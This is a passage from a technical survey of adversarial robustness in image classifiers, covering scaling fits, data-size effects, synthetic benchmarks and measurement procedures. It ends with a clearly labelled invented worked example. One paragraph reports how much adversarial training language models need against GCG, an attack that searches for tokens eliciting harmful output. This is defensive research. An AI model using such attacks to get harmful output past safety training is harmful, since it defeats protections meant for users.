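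The formula predicted the losses of networks trained on two image sets that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It also implied that earlier researchers had trained too large a network on too few images. For good images, the best way to use more computing power was to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate. Bartoldson and colleagues used this result to train a network on 500 million samples. It reached a robust error of 26.3% under AutoAttack, a record in 2024, and a standard error of 6.3%.

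The formula gives a robust error of about 10% when extrapolated to unlimited data and network size. Error would fall toward that level extremely slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as their largest run used.

If the extrapolation is right, most of the 26.3% is still excess robust error. The attack cost would be at most about 10 points, and perhaps close to that, because the best ordinary classifiers make almost no mistakes on clean CIFAR-10 images. But one should not lean heavily on the 10%. Let $x$ be the number of training images divided by 5 million, and compare two possible error curves:

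$$0.10+0.30\,x^{-0.1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.40\,x^{-0.072}.$$

One curve levels off at 10% and the other falls to zero, but they differ by less than 0.1 points between 5 million and 100 million images. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, repeated runs of the same training method varied by about 0.12 points. Bartoldson and colleagues had many such curves for networks of different sizes, which constrains the fit better than a single curve. Even so, two of their formulas give $E$ values of 0.48 and 0.52, and both assume perfect generated images, which no one has yet produced.

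### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence of a limit near 10%. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify these attacked images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person did with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

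If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average robust error would be 9.5%, close to the extrapolated 10%. The agreement is suggestive, but the human study was very small and its participants knew what it was about.

An error on an invalid image may still be avoidable. By the definition of robust error, a classifier should still answer "horse" when an attacked horse looks like a dog. The error is unavoidable only if the horse conflicts with another image, such as a real photograph of a dog within $r$ of the same altered picture. People's confusion makes such a conflict plausible, but Bartoldson and colleagues did not search for one. The earlier floor calculations found no conflicts at this radius between two CIFAR-10 classes, although a sample of a few thousand images would miss most of them.

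The 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, are neither a lower nor an upper bound on attack-induced error. The perturbations were chosen to fool one network, and a different classifier would have faced different ones. The attack wasn't designed to fool people either, so the study doesn't measure how robust people are.

In the other 1,902 failures, at least some observers could recognize the image after the attack, which suggests that a better classifier could too. These failures account for 19 of the 26.3 percentage points of robust error. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the test set, the network's robust error fell only to 20.5%.

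### Newer scaling fits

Two more recent fits concern the size of the model rather than the amount of data. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the success rate of attacks on image models with $p$ parameters follows the line

$$141.18-13.39\log_{10}p$$

in per cent, so a tenfold larger model is fooled 13 points less often. The attacks in this average are random perturbations, masks and natural changes such as blur, not small worst-case perturbations. The line also reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, so it can't tell us where the error would level off.

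For language models, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computation adversarial training needs to reduce an attack's success rate to 10%. The attack, GCG, searches for harmful tokens (the word pieces a model reads). The required computation grows as model size raised to a power between 0.55 and 0.66, depending on which model size is left out of the fit, so a model ten times larger would need about four times as much. The experiment can't separate the effect of data from that of model size, because the number of training rounds falls from 60 for the smallest model to 5 for the largest. The result also depends on the attack used in training, since no model reached the 10% target after training against a weaker attack that used random tokens.

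### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that under the Gaussian and Bernoulli models, more training data can increase the difference in error on clean inputs between an adversarially trained classifier and an ordinary one. Adversarial training tends to raise this error.

The effect occurs even with a single coordinate. Suppose the coordinate, multiplied by the label, has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and its weight $w$ must be between $-1$ and 1. An ordinary learner sets $w$ to 1 if the training sample average is positive and to $-1$ if it is negative. An attacker with radius $r$ can lower the score by $r|w|$. A learner that maximizes its attacked score on the training sample therefore makes the same choice as the ordinary learner if the sample average is larger than $r$ in absolute value, and otherwise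 sets $w$ to 0. The table gives average scores on fresh examples, where higher is better.

| Training examples | Ordinary learner, clean | Robust learner, $r=0.3$, clean | Robust learner, $r=0.6$, clean | Robust learner, $r=0.6$, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.184 | 0.162 | −0.195 |
| 10 | 0.443 | 0.365 | 0.188 | −0.038 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.079 | −0.016 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

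At $r=0.3$ the coordinate remains useful under attack, but the robust learner needs more examples to learn this. The gap on clean inputs grows from 0.007 to 0.078 and then closes. At $r=0.6$ the attacker can more than cancel the coordinate, so the learner should drop it. With more data it does so more reliably, and the clean score eventually falls to zero. The gap keeps growing even though the robust learner's scores under attack keep improving.

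*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) distinguishes similar cases by the attacker's strength. More data help against a weak attacker and can hurt against a strong one. Against an attacker of intermediate strength, the loss can fall, rise and fall again as data increase. The example reproduces this pattern if we add a second coordinate with mean 0.61 and keep $r=0.6$. The robust learner's total clean score is about 0.50 with 10 examples, drops to 0.38 with 1,000 and reaches 0.61 in the limit. The learner discards the first coordinate with far less data than it needs to reliably keep the second.

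In this example, more training data lowers accuracy on clean inputs but not on attacked ones. Such results are a reason not to use clean accuracy to judge whether an adversarially trained classifier has enough data.

### When adversarial training raises the robust error

With too little data, adversarial training can also increase robust error itself. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 against an attacker who covers a patch of 2 by 2 pixels. Adversarial training gave a lower robust error than ordinary training when there were many images, but a higher one when there were few. They find this problem with what they call directed attacks and prove lower bounds on the harm.

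A linear classifier shows how an attack on the useful part of the input can have this effect. Suppose one coordinate carries the signal and always equals $s$ times the label, while 1,000 others are standard Gaussian noise. The attacker can change only the signal coordinate, by up to $r<s$. With few training examples, the noise alone can separate the two classes in the training set, with a maximum margin of $\gamma$. The classifier with the widest overall margin combines the signal and the noise in the ratio $s:\gamma$. In adversarial training, the attack reduces the signal to $s-r$, so the ratio becomes $(s-r):\gamma$ and the classifier relies more on the noise.

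At test time, the attacker reduces the signal to $s-r$ for both classifiers. Their robust errors are

$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{s(s-r)}{\gamma}\right)\ \text{with ordinary training and}\quad \bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{(s-r)^2}{\gamma}\right)\ \text{with adversarial training.}$$

With 50 training examples, $\gamma$ is about 4.4. For $s=4$ and $r=2$, ordinary training gives a robust error of about 3% and adversarial training about 18%. A classifier that used only the signal coordinate would have no robust error, so all of both errors is excess error. With well over 2,000 examples, the noise can no longer separate the training set. Both methods then put all their weight on the signal, and the difference between their robust errors disappears.

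In this example, adversarial training weakens the evidence that a small sample gives for the right rule. More labelled examples would restore that evidence, and unlabelled ones may too. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) presents a regression problem in which robust training on a small sample raises the error on clean inputs. A model fitted to the labelled data by ordinary training then predicts target values for unlabelled inputs. Robust training on the combined data gives a lower robust test error than either ordinary or robust training on the labelled data alone.

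## Experiments that tell the two kinds of error apart

Nobody can compute the optimal robust error for photographs or be sure of the right label for every attacked image. Several researchers have therefore built image tasks in which a program can compute the correct label or the best classifier, then examined which errors remain when training data are plentiful.

### Drawings with computable labels

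*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) introduces Squiggles, a collection of 60 by 60 pixel drawings, each showing one curve. The classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. Each drawing starts from a latent code, a list of 1,200 random numbers that determines the curve's shape. A program computes 100 points on the curve, checks for a crossing and draws the picture, so it can supply as many correctly labelled examples as needed.

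They trained a standard convolutional network, a ResNet-34, on different numbers of drawings for the same number of steps. More data lowered the standard error, with accuracy rising from 89.35% with about 33,000 drawings to 97.95% with about 2 million and 98.75% with 66 million. Yet a PGD attack with a Euclidean radius of 0.15 cut the accuracy of the network trained on 66 million drawings to 12.86%. Spread evenly over the 3,600 pixels, a perturbation of that size changes each one by 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one grey level in an ordinary image file.

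Another attack changed the latent code instead of the pixels, so its result was always a drawing that the program could have produced. Such drawings lie on the data manifold, the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. Because the attack could add or remove a crossing, the program recomputed the true label each time. Accuracy was still 94.8% at the most damaging of nine attack sizes. Changes larger than that did less harm, partly because they often made the curve easier to classify.

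The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, since distance between latent codes differs from distance between pictures. A fairer comparison uses a second network, which Kindermans and Staats trained on the drawings with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel. This noise has a typical length of $0.08\times60=4.8$, so a perturbation of length 0.15 stays well within the region that the noisy drawings fill. Under the same pixel attack, the second network had an accuracy of 92.84%. If PGD found most of its failures, the optimal robust error at this radius is at most about 7%, and about 80 points of the first network's 87% robust error were excess.

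More clean drawings would probably not have removed this excess, because the attack moves inputs to places where the distribution has no examples. A linear classifier shows why. Suppose inputs have 100 coordinates, of which the first equals the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and the other 99 are always zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its coordinate, so 99 weights keep their initial values however many examples there are. If these are all 1 and training brings the first weight to 2, the boundary is only $2/\sqrt{103}\approx0.2$ from every example. If the classifier used only the first coordinate, the boundary would be 1 away. Noise in the 99 empty coordinates or a penalty on large weights would make training shrink the 99 weights.

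The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that even the Bayes classifier can be wrong on inputs the distribution leaves out, without any increase in its standard error.

The space around the manifold gets harder to cover as the number of pixels grows. Kindermans and Staats repeated the experiment at 120 by 120 pixels, where keeping the change per pixel the same requires a radius of 0.30. The network trained with noise was 88.52% accurate under attack, compared with 92.84% at the lower resolution, even though clean drawings were easier to classify at the higher resolution.

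The two kinds of error also tended to affect different sorts of drawings. Of the drawings that the first network misclassified without an attack, 53% were within a latent distance of 0.01875 of a change in the true label, compared with 6% of all drawings. Pixel attacks succeeded on easy and difficult drawings alike, but after noise training, successful attacks were mostly on difficult ones. Noise training could also have smoothed the classifier in other ways, so the improvement doesn't prove that missing coverage caused every error the training removed.

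### Networks compared with a known Bayes classifier

In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) fitted a probability model to real images of each class and sampled new images from it, so that they could compute the whole distribution of the new images. They made 12 data sets of faces and three of handwritten digits this way. The Bayes classifier picks the class whose model gives the image a higher probability density, and its accuracy was close to 100%.

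In Richardson and Weiss's model, each class consists of many flat, low-dimensional sheets with a little noise around them. If the noise is equally small around every sheet, the Bayes boundary runs halfway between the classes. They prove that almost every image is then safe from perturbations smaller than half the distance between the nearest sheets, regardless of the number of pixels. If one class is much thinner than the other in some direction, the Bayes boundary can pass very close to the thin class.

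The Bayes classifier's vulnerability in the second case may be avoidable. As in the earlier example with all of class 1 at the point 0, a classifier that assigns a larger region to the thin class can have a much lower robust error than the Bayes classifier.

For the data sets with equal noise, Richardson and Weiss measured how large a Euclidean perturbation an attacker needed on average. In the task of telling smiling faces from others, the results were:

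| Classifier | Average successful perturbation |
|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

On the face images, changes below about 1.5 were almost invisible and changes of about 3 were obvious. Convolutional networks were vulnerable on all 15 data sets, and they did not become significantly more robust as the number of training images grew to 1 million. Making them wider or deeper didn't help either. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is trained to separate classes with a wide margin and can fit curved boundaries, was robust after training on the same images as the convolutional networks. Those images therefore contained enough information for a more robust rule.

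This is strong evidence that small samples were not the main cause of the convolutional networks' errors. It is weaker evidence about adversarial training, because the million-image experiment used ordinary training. The figure of 2.23 may also be too high, because a radial kernel's output can be very flat, which may weaken attacks that follow gradients. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the radial machine was again more robust than a convolutional network, but its standard accuracy was 7% lower on average.

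### Attacks on the manifold as training sets grow

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images, with five random starts for each training set size. Their artificial data set, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, rotated, scaled and slanted. One attack changed pixels by up to $r=0.3$, and another changed only the letter's shift, rotation, scale and slant.

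As the training set grew, both the standard error and the success rate of attacks on the manifold fell. The success rate of pixel attacks barely changed under ordinary training but fell under adversarial training. When Stutz and colleagues looked for the undistorted letter closest to a pixel-attacked image, they almost always recovered the original. The perturbations therefore led almost straight off the manifold, as in the linear example with 99 empty coordinates.

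They conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially the same as ordinary generalization. But the two can differ. In the earlier experiment with concentric spheres, an attack on the manifold found errors that random test inputs almost never reveal.

Their success rates count only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. If the success rate is $s$ and the standard error is $e$, the robust error is $e+(1-e)s$. The robust error can therefore fall even when the success rate stays the same. For example, if the success rate stays at 60% while the standard error falls from 30% to 10%, the robust error falls from 72% to 64%.

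### Fragile features

According to a rival account, attacks work because they change real patterns in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $g$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb E[y\,g(x)]$ is positive. It is robust if

$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{x'\in B_r(x)}y\,g(x')\Big]$$

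is still positive, so that it remains useful after the worst perturbation. A useful feature that fails this condition is fragile. In Dan and colleagues' example with 50 coordinates, the 49 small ones are fragile in this sense, because an attacker can cancel their signal.

To look for such features in CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary images with their true labels. Accuracy was 63.3% when the wrong classes were random and 43.7% when every image in a class got the same wrong label, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations therefore contained patterns that also help to classify normal images.

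Part of this accuracy could have other causes. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that faint robust features in the perturbations explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy in the random-label version. Such leakage explains less when every image in a class gets the same wrong label, because the much stronger visible features of the original class then point to the wrong answer. Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a model can learn to classify normal images from a fully mislabelled training set even if the training images are not perturbed.

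People may recognize more of these fragile features than expected. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small but predictive parts of features that people use, such as a cat's whiskers.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed an attack that doesn't rely on shared features. It searches for a perturbation that fools one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained from different random starts, still classify the image correctly. The attack fooled its target on 98.6% of images but a newly trained network on only 0.8%. For ordinary PGD, these rates were 99.6% and 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment, accuracy on normal images was 23.7% with PGD perturbations and 2.5% with the new ones.

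Nakkiran also gave an example in which no fragile feature exists. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as $-1$ and white as $+1$, a simple linear rule withstands any attack up to $r=0.9$. A network trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels misclassified almost all test images under attack at $r=0.01$. The network was robust after one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels. The attack adds no unavoidable error here, so the vulnerability comes entirely from how the network fitted its sample.

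Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause. Their original paper already allowed for others.

### Sorting adversarial examples with several networks

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attack on one network affects others. They attacked one network, then gave the clean and perturbed images to four others trained in the same way from different random starts. To get a score, they averaged the four networks' outputs, measured how far the perturbation moved this average, and divided by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other networks also respond as if the image had changed class. A score near 0 means the attack exploited a quirk of one network, which the paper calls an adversarial bug.

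At $r=1/255$, 64.3% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a score below 0.1, compared with 0.2% at $r=8/255$. For an adversarially trained network, the share was 36.6% at $r=8/255$ and 3.5% at $r=32/255$. Small perturbations thus exploit quirks more often than large ones, which mostly change patterns that all the networks respond to.

They also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. At $r=1/255$ it lowered the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. It didn't increase the size of the perturbation needed to change the shared patterns, whereas adversarial training increased that size about fourfold in Euclidean distance.

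A "feature" can still be statistical error, because the five networks share a training set and can all learn the same chance patterns from it. The split between bugs and features therefore doesn't match the split between statistical error and error that the attacker makes unavoidable. In the earlier Gaussian problem with one training example, every random start would give the same averaged weights. The attack that raises the error to 53% would transfer perfectly and count as a feature, although nearly all of that error comes from the small sample.

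Testing the same perturbations on a classifier learned from a different example would reveal this. The noise in its weights is different, so the perturbations reduce its weighted sum by about 396 instead of 10,172, and its error rises from 0.004% to 0.008%.

Even when a fragile pattern is truly present in the distribution, a robust classifier can avoid some of the error it causes by ignoring the pattern, as in Dan and colleagues' example. The pattern then adds to the attack-induced error only through the information lost by ignoring it.

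These accounts lead to different predictions about larger training sets:

| Source of errors | More data, ordinary training | More data, adversarial training | Transfer between networks trained on separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents of a small sample | Robust error falls | Robust error falls | Rare |
| Regions without data | Robust error stays high | Robust error falls | Common only if networks extend their rules in similar ways |
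| Fragile features | Robust error stays high or rises | Robust error falls to the level that robust features allow | Common |
| Fitted label noise | Robust error can rise until the network no longer fits every label | Similar but weaker effect | Rare |

The FONTS results match the second row, though fragile features could produce the same curves. Curves from ordinary training alone can't distinguish these two causes, and neither curve shows how much of the final error is unavoidable.

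### How accurate the measurements are

A weak attack underestimates the robust error, by an amount that may depend on the size of the training set. Suppose more data reduces the true robust error from 60% to 50%, but the attack finds 90% of the failures in the network trained on less data and only 80% in the network trained on more. The measured error then falls from 54% to 40%, so the extra data appears to reduce the error by 14 percentage points instead of 10.

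Restarts and several kinds of attack reduce this problem, and an image should count as a failure if any attempt succeeds. Crawford and colleagues measured 61.6% accuracy for their adversarially trained network at $r=8/255$, using an attack that aimed at one chosen wrong class per image. Causing any wrong classification is easier than causing a chosen one, so this figure isn't comparable with accuracy under attacks that may produce any wrong class.

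A limited number of test images adds random error. With $m$ images and an observed error rate $p$, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

At an error rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 test images and 1.0 with 10,000. Stutz and colleagues ran their pixel attack on 1,000 test images. Averaging five networks evens out differences between training runs, but those 1,000 images could still be unusually easy or hard.

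Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise than testing each on separate images. Suppose that, of 1,000 images, 50 fool only the first network and 30 fool only the second. The difference in robust error is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. With a separate set of 1,000 images for each network and error rates near 50%, the margin would be 4.4 points.

### A procedure for a new data set

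Several measurements together can narrow down the sources of robust error, though no single one separates them. All of the measurements should use the same attack and perturbation radius.

1. Train networks on nested subsets, such as an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the training images, with at least three random seeds for each size. Do this with both ordinary and adversarial training. The optimal robust error doesn't depend on $n$, so any fall in the true robust error shows that the network trained on fewer images had excess error. If every network trains for the same number of epochs, those with fewer images also get fewer weight updates, which can look like an effect of sample size. Different seeds don't show how much the choice of images matters, so the smaller sizes need repeats with other subsets.

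2. Measure standard and robust error on training and test images, using held-out images to choose the epoch. A high robust error on training images points to the optimization, the architecture or images that conflict under attack. A low one with a high robust test error suggests that the sample is too small, but as the threshold example showed, even the best classifier can have such a gap.

3. Replace the attack with random noise of equal size. For a Euclidean attack, this means a random direction scaled to length $r$, and for an attack on every pixel, a change of $+r$ or $-r$ with random signs. The difference between the two error rates is the part that requires a deliberately chosen perturbation. Few errors under noise do not imply robustness. On Squiggles, PGD was far more effective than noise of the same size, and as Ford and colleagues' formula shows, rare noise errors can be close to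 an image.

4. Split the training set into two halves and train a network on each. Attack the first network and test the perturbed images on the second. As a control, also test them on a network trained on the first half with a new seed. If the attack transfers within a half but not between halves, it depends on accidents of the sample. Transfer between halves points to a shared cause, which may be the distribution or merely the shared architecture. An attack tuned closely to one network may also transfer poorly for reasons that have nothing to do with sample size.

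5. Compute the floor for the training images by counting separate conflicting pairs, as described earlier. A high floor on a large random sample is good evidence of unavoidable error, but a floor near zero says little about fresh images.

6. Fit a curve such as $E+Bn^{-\beta}$ to the robust test errors, where $E$ estimates the error with unlimited data. This $E$ belongs to one architecture and training method, so it can be well above the optimal robust error. As with the scaling fits for CIFAR-10, very different values of $E$ may fit the same measurements.

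### An invented example

All numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a data set has ten classes, 40,000 training images and 10,000 test images. After adversarial training, the average errors over three seeds are:

| Training images | Standard test error | Test error under noise | Robust training error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 30.2% | 30.6% | 3% | 63.1% |
| 10,000 | 22.4% | 22.7% | 7% | 55.1% |
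| 20,000 | 16.8% | 17.0% | 13% | 49.0% |
| 40,000 | 13.1% | 13.3% | 20% | 44.4% |

Ordinary networks fail on nearly every attacked test image at all four sizes, so their curve cannot be used to estimate how much data robust training needs.

For the adversarially trained networks, doubling the sample from 20,000 to 40,000 images lowers the robust error by 4.6 points from 49.0%. If the attack is equally effective at both sample sizes, at least 4.6 points of the robust error at 20,000 images were excess robust error. At 40,000 images, random noise adds only 0.2 points to the standard error, so almost all of the increase in error under attack requires a deliberately chosen perturbation.

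With the largest training set, the network also fails to fit its training data under attack, with a robust training error of 20%. A search finds 12 separate conflicting pairs among the 40,000 images, which makes the lowest possible robust training error 0.03%. Some classifier could therefore get nearly all the training images right under attack, but this network and training method didn't produce one. A larger network or longer training might.

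The transfer test uses perturbations made for a network trained on one half of the data. The error on the perturbed inputs is 49% for that network, 41% for a network trained on the same half with a new seed, and 35% for a network trained on the other half. If the 6-point difference between the last two holds up with other splits and seeds, it comes from the training sample. It doesn't measure the whole estimation error, because networks trained on separate halves can share weaknesses that more data would remove.

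For the learning curve, the sample doubles at each step, so under the formula each fall in the error should be a fixed fraction of the previous one. The last two falls are 6.1 and 4.6 points, a ratio of 0.754. If the falls continue to shrink at this rate, they add up to another

$$4.6\times\frac{0.754}{1-0.754}\approx14.1$$

points, which puts $E$ at about 30%. But suppose the three seeds at 40,000 images have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The 95% margin for their average is then about 1 point. If the last error were 45.4% instead of 44.4%, the same calculation would put $E$ at about 40%. If it were 43.4%, $E$ would be $-19\%$, which is impossible. The curve therefore can't tell us how much error would remain with unlimited data.

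A stronger attack then raises the measured error of the 40,000-image network from 44.4% to 47.2%. Adding generated images to the training set lowers the error to 38.5% under the same attack. If that attack misses few of the new network's failures, the optimal robust error is at most about 38.5%, and at least 8.7 points of the 47.2% were excess error. Those 8.7 points could reflect either too few images or a training method that made poor use of them.

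The fitted curve is more useful for predicting the effect of one more doubling. Under the original attack, it predicts an error of about 41% with 80,000 real images, and changing the last measurement by 1 point either way gives a range of 38% to 43%. Collecting another 40,000 images would test that prediction. If the error stayed near 44%, the next step would be to change the network or the training method, since the floor gives no evidence that the attack is causing the remaining error.
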